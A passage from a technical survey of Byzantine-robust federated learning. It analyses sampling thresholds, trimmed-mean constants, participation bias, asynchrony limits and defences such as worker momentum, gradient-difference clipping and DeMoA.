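Even then, the server has to guess how many workers are Byzantine. In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) work out how much harm a wrong guess does when all workers report.

Underestimating the number of Byzantine reports can make training fail. Chen and colleagues prove that an aggregator built to tolerate $k$ Byzantine reports may have no finite $\kappa$ when there are more than $k$, and they give the trimmed mean as an example. They also construct training problems on which the loss grows without limit, whatever the starting point and the constant step size. Ordinary gradient descent would reach the lowest possible loss on these problems, because they satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz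 condition.

Guessing too high has a bounded cost. If an aggregator tolerates $k$ Byzantine reports and only $f \le k$ are present, its constant satisfies

$$\kappa \ge \frac{k}{m-f-k}.$$

The reason is the same as for the lower bound in the previous section. When $m-k$ reports agree exactly, the aggregator must ignore the other $k$, even if some of them come from honest workers with unusual data. This also limits how small training can make the gradient. Chen and colleagues give examples in which the squared gradient stays at or above $k\zeta^2/(m-f-k)$ in the long run, unless the model never moves from its starting point.

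A combination of Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing matches the lower bound on $\kappa$ up to a factor of 84, while the plain trimmed mean attains it exactly. The direct argument in the previous section also applies here, with averages of $m-f-k$ honest values in place of $m-2f$.

If 10 of 100 reports are Byzantine, the constant is 0.125 when trimming 10, 0.29 when trimming 20 and 0.8 when trimming 40. Overestimating the number of Byzantine reports fourfold therefore raises the constant about sixfold, but the guarantee no longer holds if the number is underestimated.

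Chen and colleagues tested the trade-off by training an image classifier on 16 workers, all reporting in every round. Four Byzantine workers sent random vectors, a crude attack. When the honest workers' data differed moderately, accuracy was 24% with a trim count of 3, 74.2% with the correct count of 4, and 72.5% with 7. Setting the trim count too high lowered accuracy much only when the data differed strongly. With no Byzantine workers, raising the trim count from 0 to 7 lowered accuracy from 65.6% to 43.4% on very uneven data, but only from 80.2% to 77.9% on nearly uniform data.

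So a server should err on the high side when it guesses how many reports are Byzantine, and it can do so more freely when the workers' data are more alike. Under random sampling it has to guess high even when the data differ, because the number of Byzantine reports will regularly exceed its average.

### FedRo and the sample size it needs

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah and colleagues use these odds to derive a rule for choosing both the sample size and the trim count. Their algorithm, FedRo, runs $T$ ordinary rounds with uniform sampling, but replaces the mean with an $(m,k,\kappa)$-robust aggregator. The server fixes the sample size $m$ and the number of Byzantine workers to tolerate, $k$, before training. In each round, honest workers take $K$ local steps of size $\gamma_c$, and the server multiplies the aggregate by a second step size $\gamma_s$. The server outputs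 the model from a round chosen at random.

The analysis holds if no round contains more than $k$ Byzantine reports. With $m = 1$, the server must pick an honest worker in all $T$ rounds, which has probability $(1-b/N)^T$. If 10% of workers are Byzantine and training runs for 500 rounds, this probability is about $10^{-23}$.

For larger samples, Allouah and colleagues bound the hypergeometric tail by an exponential. Their bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins,

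$$D(\alpha, \beta) = \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta},$$

which is zero when $\alpha = \beta$ and grows as the two biases move apart. The chance that a sample contains $k$ or more Byzantine workers is at most $e^{-m D(k/m,\, b/N)}$. Over $T$ rounds the chance of failure is at most $T$ times as large. Requiring this to be at most $1-p$ gives the condition

$$m \ge \frac{1}{D(k/m,\, b/N)} \ln\frac{T}{1-p},$$

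where $k/m$ must lie between $b/N$ and one half. If it holds, training proceeds with probability at least $p$ without a round that exceeds the limit. A server that samples everyone needs no such condition.

The exponential bound is conservative. If 10 workers are sampled from 100, 20 of which are Byzantine, the bound gives a 10.7% chance of drawing five or more Byzantine workers, about four times the true probability.

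Since $k$ appears on both sides of the condition, the server cannot solve it directly for $m$. Allouah and colleagues show that a suitable $k$ exists whenever

$$m \ge m_{\text{th}} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(4T/(1-p))}{D(1/2,\, b/N)} \right\rceil + 2.$$

The 4 and the 2 allow for $k$ being a whole number slightly below $m/2$. With 10% Byzantine workers, $D(1/2,\, 0.1) = 0.511$. For 500 rounds and 99% confidence, $\ln(200{,}000) = 12.21$, and dividing this by 0.511 gives 23.9. Rounding up and adding 2 gives 26 workers. With 20% Byzantine workers, the same steps give 57.

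The threshold does not depend on the number of workers in the system, and it grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. At a 10% Byzantine share, ten times as many rounds require about five more workers per round. Google trained its keyboard model for 3,000 rounds with a few hundred phones in each. With 300 phones per round and 99% confidence, the condition would allow up to 35% of phones to be Byzantine, provided the server could sample uniformly from all of them.

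Just above the threshold, however, the server must trim nearly everything. Allouah and colleagues use a trim count of 11 for 26 reports, which leaves four values per parameter. (Their condition as stated gives 12, but the proof bounds the chance of 12 or more Byzantine reports, so 11 is enough.) They therefore derive a second threshold, above which $k/m$ is within a constant factor of the true Byzantine share:

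$$m_{\text{opt}} = \left\lceil C \ln\frac{4T}{1-p} \right\rceil + 2,$$

where $C$ is the larger of $3N/b$ and $(1/2 - b/N)^{-2}$.

If either threshold exceeds $N$, the server samples all the workers. Beyond $m_{\text{opt}}$, larger samples no longer improve the order of the error that Byzantine workers cause. Allouah and colleagues call this the diminishing return of FedRo. Without Byzantine workers, a larger sample usually keeps reducing the leading error term.

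The table applies both thresholds to 1,000 workers, 500 rounds and 99% confidence. The trim counts are the smallest for which the proof holds, and $\kappa = k/(m-2k)$ is the worst case for the trimmed mean.

| Byzantine share | At the convergence threshold | At the order-optimal threshold | κ if all 1,000 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 workers, trim 11, κ = 2.75 | 369 workers, trim 66, κ = 0.28 | 0.125 |
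| 20% | 57 workers, trim 27, κ = 9 | 186 workers, trim 64, κ = 1.1 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 143 workers, trim 69, κ = 13.8 | 308 workers, trim 131, κ = 2.8 | 0.75 |

"Order-optimal" is a weak description here. Allouah and colleagues treat the trimmed mean's $\kappa$ as proportional to $k/m$, which is reasonable only while $k/m$ is well below one half, and at the convergence threshold it is not. Also, if more than an eighth of the workers are Byzantine, $k/m$ is within a factor of four of the true share simply because it is below one half. The table is more informative. Going from 57 workers to 186 cuts $\kappa$ by a factor of eight, and going on to all 1,000 cuts it by another factor of three.

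A typical round is better than the worst case. With 26 reports and a trim count of 11, an average round has two or three Byzantine reports. With three, the formula for overestimates gives $\kappa = 11/12$, a third of the worst-case value.

### How tight the threshold is

Allouah and colleagues also prove a converse. If the confidence is at least one half and

$$m < \frac{\ln\big(T/(3(1-p))\big)}{D(1/2,\, b/N) + 2} - 1,$$

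then for a large enough population the server fails to reach confidence $p$, whatever $k$ it chooses. Both this bound and the threshold grow with $\ln(T/(1-p))$, so for a fixed Byzantine share they differ by a constant factor. The factor is large. For 10% Byzantine workers, 500 rounds and 99% confidence, the converse rules out samples of one or two, while the threshold asks for 26.

The exact hypergeometric sum shows that with 150 workers, 15 of them Byzantine (the population in one of the FedRo experiments), any sample of 15 or more keeps the chance of at least one corrupt-majority round in 500 below 1%. For a very large population with the same fraction of Byzantine workers, a sample of 19 is enough. The exact sum also allows lighter trimming. With 26 of the 150 workers sampled, a trim count of 9 keeps the total risk over the 500 rounds at 0.4%, and the worst-case $\kappa$ falls from 2.75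 to 1.1. A server that knows $N$ and has a bound on $b$ can compute this sum quickly, so there is little practical reason to use the exponential bound.

Allouah and colleagues interpret the converse as showing that any algorithm with smaller uniform samples will, with non-negligible probability, fail to converge. The lemma shows only that some rounds will have a corrupt majority. An algorithm that aggregates each round in isolation has no guarantee after such a round, but methods that limit each step or reuse earlier updates can tolerate these rounds.

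### The convergence theorem

If the sample meets the condition, the worker step size is at most $1/(16LK)$ and the product of the two step sizes is at most $1/(36LK)$, then with probability at least $p$ the average squared gradient over the run satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(x_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{5\Delta_0}{TK\gamma_c\gamma_s}}_{\text{start}} + \underbrace{\frac{20LK\gamma_c\gamma_s}{m}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + 6r\zeta^2\right)}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\frac{10}{3}\gamma_c^2L^2(K-1)(\sigma^2+4K\zeta^2)}_{\text{local drift}} + \underbrace{165\,\kappa\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+6\zeta^2\right)}_{\text{Byzantine}}.$$

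Here $\Delta_0$ bounds the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss, and $r = 1 - (m-k)/(N-b)$ is the share of honest workers that may not report in a round.

The starting term shrinks as the number of rounds grows. Larger steps also reduce it, but they increase the next two terms.

The sampling term arises because each round uses only some of the honest workers. Its noise part, $\sigma^2/K$, would exist even if every worker reported. The part with $\zeta^2$ comes from differences between the sampled workers' data and all workers' data, and it fades as the sample approaches the whole population. With 26 of 150 workers sampled and a trim count of 11, only 15 honest reports are certain, so $r$ is 0.89. In this analysis, sampling does not permanently bias training, because different workers take part each round and their differences average out.

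Local drift occurs because a worker that takes several steps alone moves toward the optimum for its own data. With $K = 1$, this term is zero.

With suitably decreasing step sizes, these three terms vanish as $T$ grows. The slowest part falls as $1/\sqrt{mT}$, so doubling the sample halves the number of rounds needed to shrink it to a given size, as in ordinary federated averaging.

The Byzantine term is the floor described in the previous section, with the $\kappa$ of the sample instead of the whole population. It does not depend on the number of rounds or the step sizes. For 150 workers with 15 Byzantine, sampling 26 and trimming 11 raises the trimmed mean's worst-case $\kappa$ from 0.125 to 2.75, so the guaranteed floor is 22 times as high. The constants are also much larger. The coefficient of $\kappa\zeta^2$ is 990, compared with 4 for gradient descent with full participation, so the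 theorem is useful for predicting how errors scale but not how large they will be.

The floor also contains gradient noise, which momentum removes when everyone reports. Allouah and colleagues consider momentum impractical here, because a server with many more workers than it samples may sample each one only a few times. Otsuka and colleagues regard the remaining noise as a serious weakness, since attackers can hide small shifts in it every round until they add up. They also object that FedRo's participation rates are too high to save much communication, and that it has no remedy if a corrupt-majority round occurs. The last objection is fair but limited, because the theorem allows for such a round with probability $1-p$ and gives no guarantee in that case.

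### When Byzantine workers report more often

Everything so far assumes that the server samples uniformly. If workers decide when to be present, Byzantine workers can simply attend more often. The formula from Maric and Abbas given earlier depends only on the overall Byzantine share $q = b/N$ and the ratio $\rho = p_B/p_H$ between the two groups' participation rates:

$$q_{\text{active}} = \frac{q\rho}{q\rho + 1 - q}.$$

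Byzantine workers make up half of the workers present once $\rho$ reaches $(1-q)/q$, which is 9 if 10% of all workers are Byzantine, 4 if 20% are, and 2.3 if 30% are. The next table shows the Byzantine share of the workers present. The number in brackets is the FedRo threshold for 500 rounds and 99% confidence if the server samples uniformly from the workers present.

| Overall Byzantine share | Equal attendance | Byzantine workers attend twice as often | Four times as often |
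|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% (26) | 18% (50) | 31% (155) |
| 20% | 20% (57) | 33% (210) | 50% (none suffices) |
| 30% | 30% (143) | 46% (4,116) | 63% (none suffices) |

A modest bias in which workers report can greatly increase the risk well before Byzantine workers become an expected majority of those reporting. When each round samples ten reporting workers from a large population that is 20% Byzantine, the chance that at least half the sample is Byzantine is 3.3% if all workers are equally likely to report, and 21% if Byzantine workers are twice as likely to report as honest ones. Once Byzantine workers are expected to make up half of those reporting, larger samples do not help, because the Byzantine share of each sample tends to be closer to the expected share.

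Attackers who time their participation need not report more often on average to break the guarantee. Maric and Abbas list several ways to do this, such as staying away while honest workers dominate and coordinating in rounds with few reports. At Google, for example, participation varies fourfold over a day. If honest phones follow that pattern and Byzantine phones are always available, a Byzantine share of 10% at the daily peak becomes 31% at the low point, and 20% becomes 50%.

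The server cannot observe $p_B$ because it does not know which workers are Byzantine, but if workers have persistent identities, it can count how often each one reports. Maric and Abbas propose capping the influence of workers whose reporting rate differs markedly from the rate expected of honest workers. This would catch Byzantine workers that always report more easily than those that time their reports well, and it would also penalise honest people whose phones are plugged in all day.

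### Why fewer reports do not always mean more risk

Random absence creates risk even if honest and Byzantine workers are equally reliable. Maric and Abbas model each worker as present independently with probability $p$, so that the number of reports follows a binomial distribution and the number of Byzantine reports among them a hypergeometric one. They call a round *exposed* if the Byzantine share reaches the aggregator's tolerance $\tau$. The probability of this, given that anyone reports at all, is

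$$P = \sum_{m=1}^{N} \frac{\binom{N}{m}p^m(1-p)^{N-m}}{1-(1-p)^N} \sum_{i=\lceil \tau m\rceil}^{\min(m,b)} \frac{\binom{b}{i}\binom{N-b}{m-i}}{\binom{N}{m}}.$$

The main example has 200 workers, 15% of them Byzantine, and an aggregator that tolerates a Byzantine share of just under a third. When each worker reports 2% of the time, about four report per round, and the Byzantine share of those reporting exceeds the aggregator's limit in just over 21% of rounds. The formula matched 50,000 simulated trials.

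As participation falls, the risk rises and then declines. The formula gives about 16% at 3% participation, 21% at 2%, and about 24% at 1%. Below 1%, the risk falls towards 15%, because in the limit every non-empty round contains a single report, which is Byzantine with probability 15%.

The number of Byzantine reports that it takes to reach a third also moves in whole steps:

| Reports in the round | Byzantine reports needed to reach a third | Chance of exposure |
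|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 1 | 28% |
| 3 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 2 | 16% |
| 6 | 2 | 22% |
| 7 | 3 | 7% |

As more workers report, the risk rises while the number of attackers needed to break the guarantee stays the same, and drops when that number increases. Averaging over the random number of reports smooths this pattern but does not remove the peak. A low exposure figure at very low participation is not reassuring either, because with one report per round, an attacker sends the only report in 15% of rounds.

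Maric and Abbas also simulated training with the coordinate-wise median while Byzantine workers sent updates with the sign reversed. At 30% participation, the squared parameter error fell below 0.001 within 300 rounds. At 3%, it levelled off near 0.01. Skipping every round with fewer than eight reports made the error decline smoothly again but slowed training. Storing updates until eight had accumulated recovered most of the lost speed.

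With eight reports, the chance that at least half are Byzantine is still about 2%, so their conclusion that the minimum of eight eliminated the poisoning is too strong. About a quarter of the rounds at 3% participation have eight or more reports, so a run of 300 rounds should use roughly one in which at least half the reports are Byzantine. A minimum number of reports lowers the risk per round but does not remove it, and a long run needs a higher minimum.

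All these formulas treat rounds as independent. Maric and Abbas point out that satellite orbits, weather and schedules link one round to the next. Bad rounds then come in clusters, so an average exposure rate understates how long an attacker may stay in control.

### Servers that cannot wait for everyone

A server that closes the round before all reports are in gives Byzantine workers another advantage, since they can always report on time. Suppose it invites 130 workers and uses the first 100 reports, which is close to Google's practice. If 20% of the invited workers are Byzantine, all 26 can report immediately and supply 26% of the reports used. The increase is limited because the server discards few reports.

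The server has no reliable deadline in an *asynchronous* network, where messages may take arbitrarily long, so it cannot distinguish a silent Byzantine worker from a slow honest one. In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) prove that learning is then impossible unless the honest workers outnumber the Byzantine ones by more than two to one. Their setting has no server, but they show that the bound also applies with a trusted one.

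For example, suppose three of nine workers are Byzantine. The server can wait for only six reports, because the Byzantine workers might never send theirs. Suppose the six reports are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. If the workers that sent 1 are Byzantine and the three missing workers are honest and hold 0, then all honest workers agree on 0, and the server must return 0. If instead the workers that sent 0 are Byzantine and the missing workers are honest and hold 1, the server must return 1. The server receives the same six reports in both cases, so no rule can be right in both.

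In general, $b$ honest workers may be late while all $b$ Byzantine workers report. Then $N-2b$ of the $N-b$ reports are honest, which is a majority only if $N > 3b$. If all honest workers are sure to report by the deadline, $N > 2b$ is enough. Information from earlier rounds does not help in the worst case, because an attacker who controls the delays can hold back the same honest workers for the whole run.

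Asynchrony also increases the unavoidable error when the honest workers are numerous enough. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure an aggregate's distance from the honest average in units of the largest distance between two honest vectors. With $h$ honest and $b$ Byzantine workers, no asynchronous method that waits for $h$ reports can guarantee an error below $2b/h$, whereas the limit with a deadline is $b/h$. To reach $2b/h$, the attacker picks $2b$ honest workers whose updates differ from the rest. It delays $b$ of them, and the Byzantine workers imitate the majority so that the server mistakes the other $b$ for attackers. For 10 Byzantine workers among 100, the unavoidable error doubles from 0.11 to 0.22.

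A version of the trimmed mean works up to the limit of $N > 3b$ if the workers run a protocol that prevents a Byzantine worker from sending different values to different recipients. Such inconsistency is not a problem with a single trusted server.

Few real networks are this adversarial. *Impact of redundancy in resilient distributed optimization and learning* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2022) instead assumes that at most $r$ workers are slow in any round, and that the server proceeds once $N-r$ have reported. It requires $N > 2b + r$, which becomes $N > 3b$ again when $r = b$. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, $r$ can be at most 79, which leaves the server with 21 reports, at least 11 of them honest.

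Meeting that condition ensures an honest majority but not an accurate model, because the missing workers' data may matter. Liu and colleagues therefore measure how redundant the data are. The data are redundant to degree $\epsilon$ if, for every group of $N-b$ workers, the best model for any subgroup of at least $N-r-2b$ is within $\epsilon$ of the best model for the whole group. The smallest such subgroup is roughly what remains after $r$ workers are late, $b$ are Byzantine and the server mistakes $b$ honest ones for attackers. With 100 workers, 10 Byzantine and 20 slow, any 60 workers must lead to nearly the same model as any 90 that include them.

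Under this condition, a robust form of gradient descent ends within a constant multiple of $\epsilon$ of the honest workers' optimum. For given data, $\epsilon$ increases with both $r$ and $b$, so waiting for more workers can partly offset the effect of tolerating more faulty ones. If all workers have the same loss function, $\epsilon$ is zero and leaving out late workers adds no error. The proofs assume strongly convex losses, which excludes most neural networks.

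FedRo's sampling error fades over many rounds because every honest worker eventually takes part. This result differs because the slow workers may be the same ones every round, for example those on old phones or poor connections. Their data would then never enter the model, and neither more rounds nor a better aggregator could make up for that.

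## Methods that survive a round with a corrupt majority

A server that samples few workers will eventually draw a corrupt majority. To limit the damage, it needs information from outside the round: an earlier estimate of the gradient, earlier messages from the same workers, or its own data. Such information helps even if honest workers form a majority in every round, because without it attackers can hide in the noise of honest gradients.

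### Why a server without memory stays inaccurate

Suppose 100 workers train a model with one parameter, ten of them are Byzantine, and the server trims ten values at each end. The honest gradients scatter around the true gradient $g$ in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and every Byzantine worker sends $g - \sigma$. About 14 of the 90 honest gradients are even lower, so the server trims only honest values. The 70 honest values it keeps average roughly $g$, but the ten Byzantine values shift the overall average to $g - 0.125\sigma$.

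Nobody would notice this shift in a single round, since the average of 90 honest gradients is typically off by $0.105\sigma$ anyway. But random errors partly cancel over time, while the attackers always push the same way, so after 100 rounds the honest errors add up to about $1\sigma$ and the attackers' shifts to $12.5\sigma$. The "A Little Is Enough" (ALIE) attack works this way.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no aggregator without memory can prevent this. Their theorem covers every *permutation-invariant* algorithm, meaning one whose output stays the same if someone shuffles the gradients among the workers in each round. An algorithm that uses only the current round's messages always has this property. Let $\delta$ be the Byzantine share and $\lambda$ the minimum curvature of the loss. For any such algorithm, there is a strongly convex problem on which the expected loss stays above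 its minimum by at least a constant times

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\lambda},$$

however many rounds the server runs.

Two scenarios with nearly identical messages show why some error is unavoidable. In the first, all workers are honest. Their gradient at $x$ is usually $\lambda x$, but with probability $\delta/2$ a worker draws an unusual training example and gets $\lambda x - s$. In the second, honest workers always get $\lambda x$, and the Byzantine workers imitate the unusual examples. The server receives the same mixture of values either way, but the best model is $x = \delta s/(2\lambda)$ in the first scenario and $x = 0$ in the second. Any answer is therefore wrong in at least one scenario, with an excess loss of about $\delta\sigma^2/(16\lambda)$.

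There must be enough Byzantine workers to match the random number of unusual examples in every round. For $t$ rounds and $n$ workers, the theorem therefore requires $\delta n \ge 4(1 + \log t)$, or about 41 Byzantine workers for 10,000 rounds.

A server that recorded which worker sent each value could tell the scenarios apart. If all workers are honest, the unusual values come from every worker in turn, but if a few are Byzantine, the unusual values always come from those few. This only works if the Byzantine workers stay the same throughout training.

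### Worker momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues propose that each worker keep a record of its own gradients. In every round, an honest worker updates its momentum

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,m_i + \alpha\, g_i$$

and sends $m_i$ instead of the new gradient $g_i$. Because the noise in successive gradients is independent, the standard deviation of $m_i$ settles at $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$, which is $0.23\sigma$ for $\alpha = 0.1$.

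In the example with 100 workers, a Byzantine value of $g - \sigma$ now lies more than four standard deviations from the honest centre, so the server trims it. To stay as well hidden as before, the attackers must send $g - 0.23\sigma$, which reduces their effect per round from $0.125\sigma$ to $0.029\sigma$.

A smaller $\alpha$ removes more noise, but it also averages over older gradients, which describe models the server has since left behind. The model must therefore move slowly. In the convergence theorem, $\alpha$ is eight times the product of the smoothness constant $L$ and the step size, and both $\alpha$ and the step size shrink as the planned number of rounds $T$ grows. If all honest workers draw from the same distribution, the average squared gradient then falls in proportion to

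$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n + \delta\right)}.$$

The error has no floor, unlike with a server that has no memory. Attackers still slow training down. If ten of 100 workers are Byzantine, the bracketed term is 0.11 instead of the 0.01 it would be with none, so the bound takes 11 times as many rounds to reach a given value.

Momentum needs workers that report often. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it averages roughly the last ten or twenty gradients, and a worker that reports in 10% of rounds takes 100 to 200 rounds to supply them. A phone may never send that many. If 300 out of a million phones report in each of 3,000 rounds, phones report 0.9 times on average, 41% never report and 37% report once. Momentum can't reduce the noise in a phone's first gradient because there are no earlier gradients to average it with.

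Momentum alone also does not protect against a corrupt majority. If the server aggregates only the momentum vectors that arrive, and most come from Byzantine workers, the attackers control the result, as they would without momentum.

### Clipping gradient differences

The method in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, called Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, prevents any ordinary round from setting the direction of training on its own. The server keeps an estimate $g_t$ of the overall gradient, and most rounds only adjust it:

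1. The server moves the model to $x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma g_t$ and notes the length of this step.
2. It flips a biased coin. With a small probability $p_{\text{big}}$ it holds a large round, and otherwise an ordinary one.
3. In an ordinary round, the server samples a few workers. Each honest one picks a batch of examples, computes the gradient of that batch at both $x_{t+1}$ and $x_t$, and sends the difference.
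4. The server shortens every difference that is longer than a clipping radius $R_t = 2L\,\|x_{t+1} - x_t\|$. It then combines the differences with a robust aggregator and adds the result to $g_t$.
5. In a large round, many more workers compute gradients on all their data. The server aggregates these robustly, and the result replaces $g_t$.

Workers may also compress the differences to save bandwidth. Honest workers can do the clipping themselves, but the server has to repeat it because Byzantine workers would skip it.

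The clipping radius depends on the last step because gradients at nearby models are similar. An honest uncompressed difference has length at most $L\,\|x_{t+1} - x_t\|$ by the definition of $L$, so clipping leaves it unchanged. After clipping, a Byzantine difference can be at most twice that bound.

Suppose the model has one parameter, with $L = 1$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and a current gradient estimate of 10. The step has length 0.1 and the clipping radius is 0.2. Even if every sampled worker is Byzantine, the new estimate lies between 9.8 and 10.2. The true gradient has changed by at most 0.1, so the round adds at most 0.3 to the error, or 3% of the estimate. With an ordinary robust aggregator, the same attackers could replace the estimate with any number. The radius also shrinks with the steps, so attackers lose influence as training converges.

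The error does persist, because ordinary rounds only add to the estimate, and it can grow until a large round replaces it. The step size must be small enough to keep this in check. The theorems require $\gamma \le 1/(L(1+\sqrt{A}))$, where $A$ grows as large rounds become rarer. For uncompressed differences and a radius of $L\,\|x_{t+1}-x_t\|$, corrupt rounds contribute

$$\frac{8u\,(2+F^2)}{p_{\text{big}}^2}$$

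to $A$. Here $u$ is the chance that an ordinary round has more Byzantine reports than the aggregator tolerates, and $F$ bounds how much longer the aggregate can be than the longest update.

Suppose 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine, ordinary rounds sample ten workers, a tenth of rounds are large, and the aggregator is a trimmed mean with $k = 4$. Then $u$ is 2.5%, $F^2$ is at most 5, and the corrupt rounds contribute about 140 to $A$. The total is about 17,000, which limits the step size to $1/(131L)$. Nearly all of $A$ comes from the aggregator's normal error in rounds where it works as intended, so tolerating the corrupt rounds barely lowers the step-size limit.

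After $T$ rounds, the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen model is at most

$$\frac{2\Phi_0}{\gamma(T+1)} + \frac{2\hat D\zeta^2}{p_{\text{big}}},$$

where $\Phi_0$ depends on the starting point and $\hat D$ is typically of the order of the Byzantine share. The first term falls as $1/T$, faster than the $1/\sqrt T$ of worker momentum, and the loss falls geometrically under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

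Gradient noise does not create an error floor, even though the server keeps no record of individual workers. This does not contradict the impossibility result, which assumes that every gradient has noise of a fixed size. In a large round, each honest worker computes its gradient on all its data, so there is no sampling noise, and the noise in the gradient differences shrinks as the steps get smaller.

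Noise-free large rounds are expensive, however. Otsuka and colleagues object that full gradients or very large batches are inefficient in deep learning. Malinovsky and colleagues accept that this kind of noise reduction works poorly for neural networks, and in those experiments they use worker momentum with a similar clipping rule:

$$g_t = g_{t-1} + A\big(\{\text{clip}(m_i - g_{t-1})\}\big).$$

This version comes without a convergence proof. The difference between two gradients on the same batch shrinks as the step gets shorter, but the difference between one worker's momentum and the previous aggregate also contains noise and the effect of that worker's unusual data. A clipping radius tied to the step length will therefore clip honest workers too. The original method may not need full gradients, though, because the thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and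 Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* includes an analysis without them.

To rule out a corrupt large round, the server must also sample more than twice as many workers as there are Byzantine ones in the whole system. If 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the aggregator tolerates 40%, the server must sample at least 50. With a million phones, 10% of them Byzantine, it must sample more than 200,000 in one round. A server could use a much smaller random sample if it accepted a small chance of failure.

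Allouah and colleagues criticise the error floor, which is larger than necessary by a factor of $1/p_{\text{big}}$. To keep the amount of computation close to that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, $p_{\text{big}}$ has to be around one over the number of examples per worker. With 500 examples on each phone, the floor is 500 times as high as necessary. Batches of 32 examples allow a larger $p_{\text{big}}$ and reduce the factor to about 16. The objection matters only if honest workers' data differ, since the floor is zero when $\zeta = 0$.

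### Remembering every worker

Otsuka and colleagues avoid corrupt majorities at the aggregator by including absent workers. Their method, DeMoA, stores a momentum vector for every worker on the server and aggregates all $n$ vectors in each round, regardless of which workers report. If 20% of workers are Byzantine, then 20% of the aggregated vectors are Byzantine in every round, so a fixed trim count is always high enough.

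Suppose five of 25 workers are Byzantine and every worker reports with probability 10%. In about a fifth of the rounds with any reports, at least half of the reports are Byzantine. Even in those rounds, DeMoA aggregates 25 vectors, 20 of them from honest workers.

When worker $i$ reports a new gradient $g_i$, its stored momentum becomes

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha p)\,m_i + \alpha\, g_i,$$

where $p$ is the participation probability. When it is absent, the server only shrinks the vector:

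$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha p)\,m_i.$$

The server then aggregates the $n$ vectors and moves the model. With $p = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the value in the experiments, the vector loses 9% of its length in each round of absence:

| Rounds absent | Share of the stored momentum that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 15% |
| 40 | 2% |

These losses balance the gains on average. If a worker's gradient is always 1, its stored value gains 0.9 in one round out of ten and loses 9% in every round, so it fluctuates around 1. At 1% participation, the stored value is multiplied by 0.991 each round, and about 40% of it remains after 100 rounds, the average wait between reports. A stored vector's weight therefore depends mostly on how many reports the worker would normally have made since its last one, even though the model may have changed a great deal in 100 rounds.

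Otsuka and colleagues justify the shrinking by comparing it with a rule that leaves an absent worker's vector $v_i$ unchanged and multiplies it by $1-\alpha$ when the worker reports. They calculate that random participation gives the unchanged vector an extra variance of $\alpha^2p(1-p)\|v_i\|^2$. This calculation omits a cross term. Without gradient noise, the correct variances are

$$\alpha^2p(1-p)\,\|g_i\|^2 \quad\text{with shrinking and}\quad \alpha^2p(1-p)\,\|g_i - v_i\|^2 \quad\text{without.}$$

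If the stored vector resembles the current gradient, as DeMoA assumes, leaving it unchanged produces less variance than shrinking it. The convergence theorem does not depend on this comparison, and shrinking does stop a worker that leaves for good from continuing to push the model in an outdated direction. But the worker's vector then approaches zero, which pulls the aggregate towards no update. If most workers left, training with a median would stall, as it does when a server replaces missing messages with zeros.

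### What DeMoA's theorem requires

All workers must report in the first round. After that, each must report independently with the same probability $p$. The step size can be at most about $p/(9.5L)$, or roughly $0.01/L$ at 10% participation, so that the model does not move too far between a worker's reports.

Under these conditions, the average squared gradient falls to a floor of order $c\,\delta\zeta^2$, where $c$ is the aggregator's constant from the $(\delta, c)$ definition. The main terms above the floor shrink as $1/\sqrt{pT}$. At 10% participation, training therefore takes about ten times as many rounds as at full participation, but the same total number of reports. Unlike with Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, rare participation does not raise the floor, and gradient noise does not contribute to it.

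There is also a limit on the Byzantine share:

$$\delta < \frac{1}{60\,c\,\big(B^2 + \alpha(1-p)\big)}.$$

The term $\alpha(1-p)$ arises because workers participate at random. Even if all honest workers have the same noise-free gradient, their stored vectors differ because they last reported at different times. At $\alpha = 0.9$ and $p = 0.1$, the standard deviation among these vectors is about 65% of the gradient's length, which makes attackers' vectors harder to distinguish from honest ones.

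Otsuka and colleagues work out the limit for $c = 10$, $B = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. At 10% participation, it allows one Byzantine worker in 540. They call the condition mild because it hardly tightens as participation falls further, but their experiments use one Byzantine worker in five, over a hundred times the limit.

Much of this gap seems to come from the proof. With the exact constant for the trimmed mean, $\kappa = f/(m-2f)$, the limit in the same example rises to 3.4%. A share of 20% also satisfies the condition if $\alpha$ is below 0.11, and the theorem prescribes a small $\alpha$ for long runs with noisy gradients. In the noise-free case with identical data and $\alpha = 0.9$, a 20% share of Byzantine workers can shift the trimmed mean by about 38% of the gradient's length, so the model would still move in a useful direction.

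DeMoA sends no extra messages, but it needs more storage on the server. For Google's keyboard model, at four bytes per parameter, the server would store 5.6 megabytes per phone, or 5.6 terabytes for a million phones. A model with a billion parameters would need four gigabytes per worker. Otsuka and colleagues suggest compressing the stored vectors and leave the details to future work.

The server must also recognise each worker when it returns. An attacker who could register new identities would add a stored vector with each one and eventually control a majority of the stored vectors. Systems that delete individual updates after each round, or reveal only their encrypted sum, cannot use the method.

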